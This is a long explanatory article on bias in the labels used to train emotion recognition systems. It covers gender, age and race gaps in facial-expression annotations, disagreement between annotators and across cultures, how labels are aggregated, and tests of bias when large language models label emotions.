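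Annotators judge the emotion of a Black person's face, which is a different task from judging the race of an angry face. A study by Cooke and Halberstadt is closer to what annotators do. According to NC State (2021), it found that adults wrongly saw anger in Black children significantly more often than in White children. There is better evidence that prejudiced people see more anger in Black faces than that any given group of annotators will do so on average.

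### A test that holds the expression equal

Experiments with students cannot show whether real training labels contain such biases. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, looked for them in datasets that developers use. They focused on happiness, which they defined as AU6 (raised cheeks) together with AU12 (raised lip corners). Labels are unbiased by their definition if

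P(happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(happy | AU6, AU12, woman)

Among faces with the same action units, annotators should label the same share of men and women as happy. Statisticians call this conditional independence, because gender gives no further information about the label once the action units are known.

Comparing the proportions of men and women labelled happy can miss annotation bias, because a composition bias in the opposite direction can cancel it out. Suppose 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women in a dataset are smiling. If annotators label every smiling woman happy but only 80 per cent of the smiling men, both groups end up with 40 per cent happy labels.

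Chen and Joo measured the action units with OpenFace. They first tested it on 24,600 web images that trained coders had labelled. Its accuracy for AU12 was 88.7 per cent for men and 88.5 per cent for women, and its accuracy for AU6 was also nearly equal between the two. They then applied it to two laboratory datasets, KDEF and CFD, and three web datasets, RAF-DB, ExpW and AffectNet. Where a dataset did not record gender, they estimated it with a classifier that was 94.5 per cent accurate. The table shows the percentage of faces labelled happy.

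| Dataset | AU6 and AU12: men | AU6 and AU12: women | AU12 only: men | AU12 only: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8 | 77.1 | – | – |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 38.3 | 48.7 |
| RAF-DB | 80.8 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 86.8 |
| ExpW | 80.1 | 87.0 | 66.3 | 77.0 |
| AffectNet, human labels | 77.8 | 86.0 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| AffectNet, automatic labels | 90.7 | 93.4 | 81.1 | 87.3 |

In RAF-DB, annotators labelled as happy 80.8 per cent of the men who showed both action units, compared with 90.5 per cent of the women. Men with a full smile were therefore about twice as likely as women with one not to be labelled happy. About 40 people labelled each image, but averaging their labels cannot remove a bias that they share. All the gaps in the table are statistically significant for the web datasets, and none are for the laboratory datasets.

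AffectNet's creators trained a neural network on the human-labelled images and used it to label about 550,000 more automatically. The network reproduced the annotators' bias, so a developer who uses the automatic labels to avoid human prejudices still inherits them. The pattern of the bias did change, however. The gap shrank from 8.2 to 2.7 points for faces with both action units and grew from 3.9 to 8.5 points for faces with neither.

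### Could the smiles themselves differ?

Coding an action unit as only present or absent doesn't distinguish a faint smile from a broad grin. If women in web photographs smile more broadly than men, even unbiased annotators would label more of the women happy. To address this, Chen and Joo repeated the analysis with OpenFace's intensity scores, and gender still predicted the happy label in all the web datasets.

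This only partly resolves the objection, because the intensity scores also contain errors. Chen and Joo argue that OpenFace is equally accurate for men and women, so any remaining gap must come from the annotators. But equal accuracy is not enough to show this if women smile more often. A detected smile is then more likely to be real on a woman's face, because more of the women's faces are really smiling and fewer could trigger a false alarm. Ordinary regression does not correct for this, a problem Axt and colleagues raise about earlier research on prejudice.

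The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect in RAF-DB. Among men with AU6, annotators labelled 63.2 per cent happy overall, 80.8 per cent if AU12 was also present and 23.2 per cent if it was not. The share with AU12 must therefore be

(63.2 − 23.2) / (80.8 − 23.2) = 69 per cent

The same calculation gives 82 per cent for women. If OpenFace is right 89 per cent of the time whether or not someone is smiling, about 96 per cent of the men's detected smiles and 99 per cent of the women's are real. If annotators then labelled all the real smiles happy and none of the false ones, the gap would be about 3 points. The actual gap is 9.7 points, so detection errors of this kind probably explain less than a third of it.

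The people in the laboratory datasets KDEF and CFD posed expressions on request, so the label is mainly the instruction they received, and an annotator's stereotype had little chance to affect it. Chen and Joo suggest that experts vet laboratory images carefully, while untrained people label web images. The results from posed pictures therefore provide little evidence about whether experts are less biased than other people. They are more useful as a test of OpenFace, because if the program misread men's smiles more often than women's, a gap should appear in these pictures too.

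The datasets are small, with 980 and 1,207 images. For faces with both action units, an estimate calculated from the published p-values and combined across the two datasets gives a gap of about 1 point in favour of men. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8 points in favour of men to 5 in favour of women, which rules out the gaps of 7 to 10 points in favour of women found in the human-labelled web datasets. For faces with AU12 only, CFD has a gap of 10.4 points in favour of women, similar to the web datasets, but the interval runs from about 7 points in favour of men to 27 in favour of women. The laboratory data are therefore too imprecise to show whether there is a gap for these less complete smiles.

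Together, these checks make annotation bias the most likely explanation for much of the gap in happy labels. They do not show what the annotators responded to, because two faces with the same AU6 and AU12 can still differ in make-up, bone structure, other muscle movements or background. An experiment could narrow this down by editing web photographs so that the same smile appears on a man and a woman, then asking separate groups of annotators to label each version.

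### Weaker evidence for anger, age and race

The pattern reverses for anger, which Chen and Joo define as a combination of AU4 (lowered brow), AU5 (raised upper lids), AU7 (tightened lids) and AU23 (tightened lips). In RAF-DB, annotators labelled 29.5 per cent of men with a lowered brow as angry, compared with 6.1 per cent of women. The figures for AffectNet's human labels were 28.7 and 11.2 per cent. In ExpW, they were 14.5 and 12.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, although ExpW showed small but statistically significant gaps for the other action units.

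These gaps look much larger than those for happiness, but the evidence for them is weaker. There were too few images to compare faces that matched on all four action units, so Chen and Joo matched them on only one at a time. A lowered brow also appears in sadness, fear and concentration. If men with lowered brows more often had tightened lips too, annotators could label more of them angry without any bias.

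OpenFace also detected AU4, the lowered brow, less accurately in men (85.4 per cent) than in women (92.8 per cent). Chen and Joo equalised its accuracy by setting a separate cut-off for each gender, which left men's at 85.7 per cent and reduced women's to 85.5 per cent. If the lower figure for women comes from more false alarms, the women classed as having lowered brows now include more with relaxed faces, and this alone would reduce the share labelled angry. The coders' images had no labels for AU7 or AU23, so nobody could check OpenFace's accuracy on those. Annotators may well see more anger in men, as the psychology experiments suggest, but the percentages labelled angry are a poor measure of how much more.

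Chen and Joo found no comparable gender gaps for other expressions, partly because those expressions are rare. Surprise makes up about 4 per cent of AffectNet's human-labelled images, and fear and disgust about 1 per cent each.

Younger people were generally more likely than older people to be labelled happy for the same action units. For AffectNet faces with AU12 only, annotators labelled 70.5 per cent of people under 40 happy, compared with 58.4 per cent of older people. In ExpW, the figures were 71.6 and 60.6 per cent. In RAF-DB, older people had the higher rate. Its comparison of two age groups appears to show the opposite, but the columns seem to be swapped. For faces with both action units, the comparison lists 90.3 per cent for people under 40, although the two narrower groups that make up this category have rates of only 83.7 and 85.7 per cent. People aged 40 to 69 have the highest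 rate, at 90.3 per cent.

OpenFace itself could cause some of the age differences. Chen and Joo tested its accuracy by gender but report no such test by age. Older people's narrower eyes could lead the program to detect AU6 in someone who is not smiling. Annotators who correctly don't label that face happy would then appear biased.

No racial group was consistently at a disadvantage across all the action-unit combinations. Among faces with both action units in ExpW, annotators labelled 81.5 per cent of Asian people, 83.3 per cent of Black people and 81.0 per cent of White people happy. Differences in the other datasets were sometimes larger. Most of the datasets contained few people who were not White.

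This result does not conflict with the experiments on prejudice, because Chen and Joo tested race only for happy labels. It is still unknown whether annotators see more anger in Black faces in these datasets, so the test cannot show whether labels caused the racial gap that Khan and Stinson found in model output.

### How biased labels affect a model

To see whether a model would learn the bias, Chen and Joo trained a neural network, ResNet-50, on ExpW and tested it on CFD. They selected the test pictures so that the same share of men and women, 36.3 per cent, were happy. The network predicted happiness for 39.2 per cent of women and 33.4 per cent of men, a gap of 0.057.

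They then changed the training labels. For each combination of AU6 and AU12, they relabelled some randomly chosen "unhappy" men as happy and some "happy" women as unhappy until the proportions matched. A network trained on the new labels predicted happiness for 36.6 per cent of women and 36.0 per cent of men. The gap fell to 0.005.

The fall supports the idea that models learn annotators' biases, but relabelling may not explain all of it. For the second network, Chen and Joo also balanced the training set so that each combination of gender and action units had 3,000 images, while they describe the first as trained on the raw dataset. A single pair of networks could also differ noticeably by chance, since five training runs of the ordinary network in a later experiment had an average gap of 0.059, plus or minus 0.035. The test set also left out the easiest faces, which probably made the original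 gap larger than it would be in everyday use.

### Calibrating a model with action units

Random relabelling deliberately makes some labels wrong, and Chen and Joo note that training on falsified data may have legal implications. Their alternative, AUC-FER, keeps the labels but adds a second training goal. A neural network converts each face into a list of numbers before choosing an emotion, and faces with similar lists tend to get the same answer. AUC-FER trains the network to give similar lists to faces with the same action units, whatever their gender or label.

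It does this with groups of three images, called triplets. The first two images have the same action units, and the third has different ones. The penalty for each triplet is

max(0, d(1,2) − d(1,3) + α)

Here d is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, and α is a margin. Suppose the first image is a smiling woman, the second a smiling man and the third an unsmiling woman. If d(1,2) is 0.8, d(1,3) is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the network has placed the two women closer together than the two smiling people, and the penalty is 0.5. Training reduces the penalty by moving the smiling man closer to the smiling woman and the unsmiling woman further from her. The penalty is zero once d(1,3) exceeds d(1,2) by at least 0.2.

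The total loss is the usual penalty for failing to match the labels plus λ times the triplet penalty. A larger λ makes the network rely more on action units and less on labels that conflict with them.

Chen and Joo compared AUC-FER with four existing methods, most of which aim to reduce composition bias. Uniform confusion, for example, trains a network to discard information about gender. The table shows the gap between men and women in predictions of happiness or anger, averaged over five runs, and how much it varied between runs.

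| Method | Happy, ResNet-50 | Happy, MobileNetV2 | Angry, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.059 ± 0.035 | 0.079 ± 0.009 | 0.064 ± 0.020 |
| Uniform confusion | 0.046 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.021 | 0.044 ± 0.025 |
| Gradient projection | 0.036 ± 0.014 | 0.070 ± 0.036 | 0.031 ± 0.031 |
| Domain discriminative | 0.076 ± 0.024 | 0.064 ± 0.029 | 0.041 ± 0.051 |
| Domain independent | 0.029 ± 0.015 | 0.062 ± 0.035 | 0.021 ± 0.018 |
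| AUC-FER | 0.006 ± 0.020 | 0.028 ± 0.029 | 0.018 ± 0.039 |

AUC-FER had the smallest average gap in all three experiments, 64 to 89 per cent smaller than with no correction. Its lead over the next best method, domain independent training, is less certain, because the two are practically equal for anger and the difference for happiness is modest given the variation over only five runs. The comparison also covers only the gap between men and women. A network can close that gap by becoming worse at recognising happy women, so a developer would need to check its accuracy for each gender before choosing a method.

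The method depends on OpenFace, so errors in the action units become errors in the training goal. If OpenFace misses the smiles of people with facial palsy, the triplet penalty will push those smiles towards unsmiling faces, even when annotators have labelled them correctly.

It also assumes that the same movement should get the same label, which makes sense for a program that recognises expressions. If the labels are meant to record felt emotion, the right label may depend on who is smiling. If men generally smile less than women for the same joy, as the experiment by Choi and colleagues tentatively suggests, a given smile could indicate more joy in a man than in a woman. The annotators of the web datasets tend to see more joy in the woman's smile, so their bias would probably make the labels a worse measure of feeling too.

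Chen and Joo suggest using the same approach wherever an objective measure can replace a subjective label, such as joint positions when annotators label what a person is doing. Lin and colleagues list subjective emotion labels among the sources of bias in speech technology, but the approach would be harder to apply to speech because voices have no close equivalent of AU12.

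## Disagreement between annotators and the labels it leaves out

A stereotype that most annotators share pushes their labels in the same direction. On many recordings, though, annotators disagree, and the developer has to turn several answers into one label. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, all of a post's annotators agreed on whether it expressed joy only 53 per cent of the time.

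### Skill, age, mood and language

Some annotators are better at reading emotion than others. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings, and a meta-analysis of 24 studies found a moderate link between alexithymic traits and poorer recognition of emotion in photographs of faces. Older adults are on average somewhat worse than younger ones at recognising anger, fear and sadness. People also tend to read ambiguous faces in line with their current mood. Because mood changes from day to day, its effect should mostly be noise in a large pool of annotators.

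In an experiment described in *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025), people with schizophrenia recognised posed expressions less well than other participants, as earlier research had found, but recognised spontaneous expressions better than both comparison groups. A developer who screened annotators with posed faces might therefore turn away people who are good at reading spontaneous ones.

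Annotators also need words for what they see. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness and Amharic no exact term for surprise. It also cites a finding that about half of a set of machine translations from English to Chinese failed to preserve the original emotion. If a developer translates a labelled English dataset and keeps its labels, some may no longer fit the translated sentences.

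### Reading one's own culture and other cultures

People recognise emotions in strangers from distant cultures more often than expected by chance, but they tend to do better with people from their own. In *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, a meta-analysis of 97 studies, Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) found that this own-culture advantage averaged 9 per cent and was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those living in the same country. Members of a majority group were worse at judging members of a minority than the other way round. If a developer recruits annotators mainly from the majority, labels for minority participants are therefore likely to be the least accurate.

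The in-group advantage also applies to voices. Laukka and Elfenbein (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, combined 37 studies of speech melody and of sounds such as laughter, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised emotions more accurately in speakers from their own culture, and the gap grew with cultural distance. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, listeners in Poland and the United Kingdom were on average 6 per cent more accurate than listeners in India and Hong Kong.

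In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, Canadian and Chinese listeners chose the intended emotion about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Both groups did better than chance even in languages they did not know.

Cong and colleagues ran one of the largest tests with faces. They filmed Dutch and Chinese people recalling emotional events from their lives, then asked the same people to pose the emotions. They showed 64 silent clips to each of 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese participants, who picked one of eight emotions for each clip. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that each group would do better than the other on clips from its own culture. Instead, the Dutch participants did better on both sets, and both groups found the Chinese expressions easier to recognise.

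This result does not rule out an own-culture advantage, because a general difference in skill can hide one. Suppose accuracy depends on the viewers' skill, the clarity of the clips and a bonus m for a shared culture. If s is the Dutch viewers' lead in skill, then

Dutch lead on Dutch clips = s + m

Dutch lead on Chinese clips = s − m

For posed expressions, the two leads were 5.3 and 2 percentage points, so the Dutch participants' lead in skill (s) is about 3.7 points and the bonus (m) is about 1.7. The two leads differed significantly, so the bonus is statistically reliable, but it is far below the average in the 2002 meta-analysis. The Dutch participants were seven years younger on average, which may account for some of their lead in skill.

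Earlier studies that used spontaneous expressions had mixed results on whether there is an own-culture advantage. Cong and colleagues describe one that found it for anger and disgust, one that found it for spontaneous but not posed expressions, and one that found none, though only 3 of the 15 "American" expressions in that last study came from Americans. An own-culture advantage probably exists, but its size for unposed behaviour in everyday recordings is uncertain.

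The best remedy for the in-group advantage depends on its cause. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* describes two proposed explanations. People may try harder when they judge their own group, or cultures may teach slightly different ways of expressing an emotion. Better pay or instructions could help with motivation, but if expressions differ, annotators need to know the local style. An annotator's race is a poor substitute for that knowledge. In *Cultural in-group advantage*, which compared African American, European American, African and European students, the advantage sometimes followed culture but followed race less often.

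#### The same event in six countries

Belay and colleagues studied disagreement between countries. They wrote 400 questions about how someone would feel in a given situation, such as after not tipping a waiter, and asked them in Ethiopia, Germany, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. At least five people per country answered each question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the researchers took each country's majority answer. For not tipping, the majority chose "guilt" in four countries and "neutral" in Germany and the Emirates.

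Germany and India had the lowest agreement of any two countries, with the same majority answer on 29 per cent of questions. Ethiopia and the Emirates had the highest, at 55 per cent, but this figure overstates their agreement because "neutral" was a common answer in both. If two countries each answered "neutral" 60 per cent of the time and divided the rest equally among the five emotions, they would match on 39 per cent of questions by chance.

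The lower figure doesn't measure only cultural differences either, because two panels of five people from the same country would also disagree on some questions. Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between individuals. A few answers suggest that such disagreement is common. For example, the majority in Germany answered "neutral" to having their parents arrange a marriage for them without asking.

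The participants described how they themselves would feel, so the figures do not show how well people recognise emotions in others. The figures are still relevant to labelling because an annotator who has only a short text often has to imagine being in the situation. Two annotators who would feel differently in that situation may then give different labels, even if both understand the text correctly.

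### Observers' labels and the person's own

Li and colleagues tested whether annotators label a post more accurately when they resemble its author. Six people labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. The researchers compared each group's majority labels with the author's own.

They measured precision, the share of an annotator's chosen emotions that the author had also chosen, and recall, the share of the author's emotions that the annotator found. The F1 score combines the two:

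F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One author introduced a pet dove and ticked love, excitement and optimism. An annotator who ticked love and joy would have a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.4. The table shows the averages across all emotions. It also shows F1 after the researchers merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups.

| Source of the labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven groups |
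|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Observers often missed what the author had ticked even with only seven groups of emotions to choose from, so confusion between similar emotions such as joy and excitement explains only part of the mismatch. Observers did best when the wording was explicit, such as a thank-you in a post that the author had labelled "gratitude". They did poorly on posts from Reddit discussions, which they saw without the rest of the conversation.

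When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, those who resembled the author did only slightly better than the others. Their average recall was 0.39, compared with 0.35, and their F1 was 0.30, compared with 0.28. Both differences were statistically significant. The difference in precision, 0.32 compared with 0.30, fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). The experiment cannot show whether age, gender or race was responsible, because similar annotators shared all three with the author.

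Voting made the difference look larger. For annotators unlike the author, the median F1 of the majority label was zero, so on at least half the posts it shared no emotion with the author's own labels. When three people choose from a long list of emotions, the majority label can easily be empty. If one person ticks joy, another pride and the third excitement, no emotion has two votes.

Observers seem to do better with more context. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to describe a recent emotional event and label their own feelings. A chatbot asked guiding questions and assembled the answers into a story of about 95 words. Five other people read each of 500 stories and tried to name the writer's emotions. Their F1, averaged across emotions, was 0.47 for positive emotions and 0.45 for negative ones, compared with around 0.3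 for the social media posts.

The two studies used different lists of emotions, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The storytellers were also trying to explain what had happened to them, which few people do when they post a picture. Even so, observers missed much of what the storytellers felt. They chose fewer emotions than the storytellers did, averaging 3.4 positive labels per story instead of 4.1, and rated negative feelings as slightly less intense.

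### Errors in self-report

These comparisons treat the person's own label as correct, but first-party labels have errors too. In Li and colleagues' study, two researchers checked the writers' labels for obvious mismatches with their posts, and a third settled disagreements. They flagged 9.2 per cent of the labels as doubtful but kept them, because a writer might have felt something that the post does not show. For the same reason, the figure is at best a rough estimate of careless answers.

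Many authors ticked "neutral" for their own posts even when the posts contained clear signs of emotion. Some may have written emotional words without feeling much. Others may have felt something and failed to recognise it, as someone with alexithymia might after an argument that left them tense. The label is the same in both cases, and asking again might not help, because people cannot report a feeling they do not notice.

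People also use rating scales differently. Suppose two people are equally calm at one moment and equally angry at another. On a scale from 1 to 9, one answers 2 and 8, while the other avoids the ends of the scale and answers 4 and 6. The second person's answers have a shifted offset and a flattened slope, like the scores in the earlier worked example. If cautious answers are more common in one culture than in another, comparisons between the two cultures' labels will be biased.

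Asking each person which of the two moments made them angrier would avoid this problem, because both people would choose the same one. But the answers could not show which person was angrier, so a company comparing customers or job applicants would still need a common scale.

Self-reports are also hard to average. A developer can hire ten observers, but only one person had the feeling, and repeated questions may annoy that person or change the feeling.

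The choice between self-reports and observers' labels depends on the program's purpose. Tracking a patient's mood requires the patient's own account, despite its flaws. A program that helps people practise for an interview should predict how others will see them, so observers' labels are the right target even when they are wrong about what the speaker feels.

### What averaging removes

When annotators give numerical ratings, developers usually take the mean. Suppose that each rating is the true value plus a bias s shared by all the annotators and an independent error with variance σ². For k annotators, the expected squared error of the mean is

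s² + σ²/k

Only the second term shrinks as the developer adds annotators. The table uses a bias of 1 point and an independent variance of 4.

| Annotators | From shared bias | From independent errors | Total | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 96% |

Increasing the number of annotators from 1 to 4 removes 60 per cent of the error, while increasing it from 16 to 100 costs far more and removes only 17 per cent of the error remaining at 16.

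A varied panel can be more accurate than a larger one whose members share a bias. If 8 of the 16 annotators have the 1-point bias and the other 8 have none, the bias of the mean falls to 0.5. The total error is then 0.5, with 0.25 from the squared bias and 0.25 from random variation, which is less than half the error of 100 annotators who all share the bias. If the two halves were biased by the same amount in opposite directions, their biases would cancel.

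### What a majority vote leaves out

Categories such as anger and sadness cannot be averaged, so developers usually take a vote. Suppose that 80 per cent of people in group A would call a certain clip angry, and the rest would call it sad. In group B, 30 per cent would call it angry and 70 per cent sad. The expected votes depend on who is in the pool:

| Annotators from group A | Annotators from group B | Votes for angry | Votes for sad | Label |
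|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 | 1.2 + 2.8 = 4 | Angry |
| 2 | 8 | 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 | 0.4 + 5.6 = 6 | Sad |

The clip and everyone's opinion of it are the same in both rows, but the ground-truth label changes. The label also depends on chance. If the developer drew another ten people in the same proportions as in the first row, "sad" would win outright about one time in eight, and the vote would be tied more than one time in five.

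When labels are decided by majority vote, the dataset lists a clip as "angry" whether six of ten annotators chose that label or all ten did. If a group makes up a fifth of the annotators and consistently sees something different from the rest, its view loses every vote. If ratings are averaged instead, a small group at least shifts the result slightly.

The loss affects what a model learns. Most classifiers train with a penalty called cross-entropy, which for two labels is

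−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to "angry" and q is the target. After a majority vote, q is 1. The penalty is then 0.51 when p is 0.6 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so training pushes p towards 1. If the developer keeps the vote shares instead, q is 0.6. The penalty is then 0.67 when p is 0.6 and 1.85 when p is 0.99, so training pushes p towards 0.6, the share of annotators who chose "angry".

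### Why agreement does not prove that labels are right

Low agreement between annotators reveals a problem, because two different labels for the same clip cannot both be the only correct one. High agreement, which developers often treat as a sign of good labels, is weaker evidence because annotators can all make the same mistake. If ten annotators label every smile as happy, they agree perfectly but mislabel every polite smile.

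Rare labels also inflate simple agreement. In Li and colleagues' study, annotators agreed unanimously on whether a given emotion was present in 70 per cent of cases, and 87 per cent for grief. Most of the agreement on grief must come from posts that clearly expressed none, since few posts about everyday life do. Yet the same annotators' F1 scores against the authors' labels were around 0.3.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Jaiswal's *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023). Speakers answered questions meant to evoke emotions and rated their own valence and arousal. Eight online workers then rated each short clip of the answers on the same two scales. In one condition, the workers heard clips from different speakers in random order. In the other, they heard the clips from each answer in their original order.

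Hearing the clips in order brought the workers' average ratings closer to the speakers' own. When the speakers were under stress, the typical difference fell from 1.20 to 1.14 points for valence and from 2.03 to 1.96 for arousal. Without stress, it fell from 1.20 to 1.12 for valence and from 1.82 to 1.67 for arousal. But the workers disagreed with one another more, with a measure of their disagreement rising from 1.07 to 1.14 for valence and from 1.55 to 1.62 for arousal. Jaiswal suggests that context influences people differently.

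The changes are small, between 3 and 8 per cent, but they show that agreement can rise while accuracy falls. A developer who chose the procedure with the highest agreement would have picked the labels further from what the speakers reported.

Models that judged one clip at a time predicted the random-order valence ratings with a typical error of 1.13, compared with 1.20 for the ratings given in order. The random-order workers had the same limited information as the models, so their labels were easier to imitate. Testing a model would therefore not have corrected the choice of valence labels. For arousal, the models did slightly better on the in-order ratings, though that difference could be due to chance.

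### Ways to handle disagreement

Many developers train their annotators or make them pass a test. Jaiswal's workers, for example, had to pick the more pleasant and the more aroused of two clips before they could start. This removes people who have misunderstood the task. Longer training with examples teaches everyone the same rules, so agreement should rise whether or not the rules are right. To find out whether training improves the labels, a developer would have to compare trained and untrained annotators with the speakers' own reports. Jaiswal did find that showing annotators more of the conversation brought their labels modestly closer to speakers' own reports.

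Some developers also discard annotators who often disagree with the majority. This works well against people who click at random, but it can also remove the only annotators who know a speaker's culture, because they will disagree with the others most often on the clips they label correctly.

Recruiting a more varied panel helps if the recruits' errors differ from those of the existing annotators. Li and colleagues' results suggest that matching annotators to authors by age, gender and race helps only modestly, as it raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.04. Experience of a speaker's culture or language may be a better criterion for choosing annotators. A varied panel also needs a method of merging labels that preserves its differences, because a majority vote can discard the new annotators' views.

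Keeping the full distribution of labels avoids that loss and takes almost no extra work once the annotators have finished. Jaiswal recommends considering it because context did not affect all workers alike. The main limit is the number of annotators. With ten people and a true split of 60 to 40, the measured share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a result of 50 or 70 per cent would not be unusual. With three people, the only possible shares are 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent. Sun and colleagues report that having five observers per story limited how precisely they could estimate the variation between people.

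#### Modelling the annotators

A developer can also build a model that predicts how each annotator would label a recording. In a simple version, the network has a shared part that analyses the recording and a small part for each annotator that learns their labelling habits, such as rarely using "angry". The developer can then average the predictions with any weights, such as giving two groups of annotators the same total weight even if one group was larger.

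Modelling each annotator individually requires many labels from each person. The annotators in Li and colleagues' study labelled about ten posts each, which is far too few to learn how someone uses 28 labels. Modelling groups of annotators requires less data per person, but it treats everyone in a group alike.

In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured what group modelling can achieve, though for the sound quality of speech rather than emotion. Men rated the clips slightly higher than women did, averaging 2.99 compared with 2.89. The gap was 0.17 points for the worst clips and 0.03 for the best, so subtracting a fixed amount would not remove it. A model trained on everyone's average ratings predicted men's ratings more accurately than women's, with mean squared errors of 0.372 and 0.430, even though more women than men had rated the typical clip.

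Ren and colleagues then trained a model to predict the overall average rating, the men's average and the women's average. Its error fell by 18 per cent for the overall ratings, 11 per cent for men's and 15 per cent for women's. The correlation with the overall ratings rose only from 0.853 to 0.862, so the model improved more at predicting how high the scores were than at ranking the clips.

The separate predictions contributed little to the improvement. Measured against women's ratings, the new model's overall prediction had an error of 0.366, the same as its prediction made specifically for women. Against men's ratings, the error was 0.335 for the overall prediction and 0.332 for the one made specifically for men. The benefit seems to have come from training on more detailed labels, which is a reason to keep annotators' individual ratings even if the finished product gives only one answer.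 The result may differ for emotion labels, because annotators can disagree about which emotion is present as well as how strong it is.

### When a system needs one answer

A crisis line's software must either alert a counsellor or leave the call in the queue. A single label suits such systems because it is easy to test, explain to the people it affects and compare between products. It also works well when annotators disagree mostly through carelessness. If nine annotators hear distress in a call and a distracted tenth does not, a majority vote removes the error without losing useful information.

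The best action does not always match the majority label. Suppose that missing a distressed caller is five times as harmful as a false alarm. The software should then raise an alert whenever the probability of distress exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. If four out of ten annotators heard distress in a call, the majority label is "not distressed", and a model trained on such labels would learn to leave similar callers waiting. A model trained on the vote shares would estimate a probability of distress of about 40 per cent and alert a counsellor.

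The developer can keep the annotators' disagreement in the training data and apply the threshold only when the system has to act. The developer would still need to check that threshold against what callers later said about themselves, because the share of annotators who hear distress can differ from the probability that the caller is distressed.

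## AI models that label emotions

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so some developers label emotions with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, or with a vision-language model, which also accepts images. Such a model is another kind of receiver. It may label recordings that will later train a smaller program, or it may score people directly, for example in a job interview. When it scores people directly, the developer needs no emotion dataset, so there are no training labels to inspect for bias.

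### From prompt to label

The developer first puts the recording into a form that the model accepts, such as a written description of a scene or 32 still frames from a video. A prompt then states the task and usually lists the permitted labels. The model computes a score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. With only anger and fear on the list,

P(anger) = exp(z_anger) / (exp(z_anger) + exp(z_fear))

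The software either always picks the most probable label or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A script then extracts the label and discards replies that are not on the list.

A description of a tense man might fit anger and fear equally well, but the word "man" adds 0.4 to the model's score for anger because its training text contained many angry men. This raises the probability of anger from 50 to 60 per cent. Software that samples labels according to their probabilities would label about 60 per cent of such men angry, while software that takes the most probable label would label all of them angry. If the description clearly indicates fear, so that fear initially scores 3 points higher than anger, the same 0.4 raises the probability of anger only from about 5 to 7 per cent.

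The order of the labels in the prompt can also change the answer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test models that accept speech. The accuracy of one Voxtral model varied by only 1.75 points across male and female voices with American, British and Indian accents, while reversing the options lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5.25 points. A developer can shuffle the labels for each recording, which turns a constant preference for the first or last label into random noise.

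A study described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) found that language models associated different English dialects with different stereotypes. In models that process both sound and images, a face can also affect how the model processes a voice. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa and Niculae, 2026) paired the same audio with different faces and found that transcription accuracy changed by up to 4.05 percentage points. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues) used a similar design for ratings of language proficiency and found a different pattern in English and Korean. None of these experiments measured emotion labels, but models also encounter dialects and faces when they label emotions.

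### Changing only the gender in a caption

In a 1976 experiment, people who watched the same reaction from an infant tended to call it anger if they thought the child was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on six language models, using 1,000 automatically written captions of photographs and a second version of each with the gender swapped, changing "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she". Each model chose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26, and the researchers tested whether each emotion's share of the labels differed between men and women.

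GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed no significant differences. GPT-4o mini showed one for doubt or confusion, Mistral-7B one for pleasure, and LLaMA 3.3 two, for anticipation and sensitivity. These four differences, which Herbert and colleagues treat as evidence of bias, are fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance from their 155 tests at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. None would survive a standard correction for the number of tests.

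The results don't show that the models are unbiased either, because the tests treat the two sets of captions as unrelated. Suppose a model chooses anger for 100 captions about men and for 80 of the matching captions about women. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.15. But if 75 pairs received the label in both versions, then 25 received it only for the man and 5 only for the woman. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand times. A paired analysis of the same data could therefore reveal biases that the unpaired tests missed.

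A model can also pass the bias test by assigning too many emotions. TinyLLaMA chose about 12 of the 26 for every caption, which limits how much its labels can differ between men and women but makes them nearly useless.

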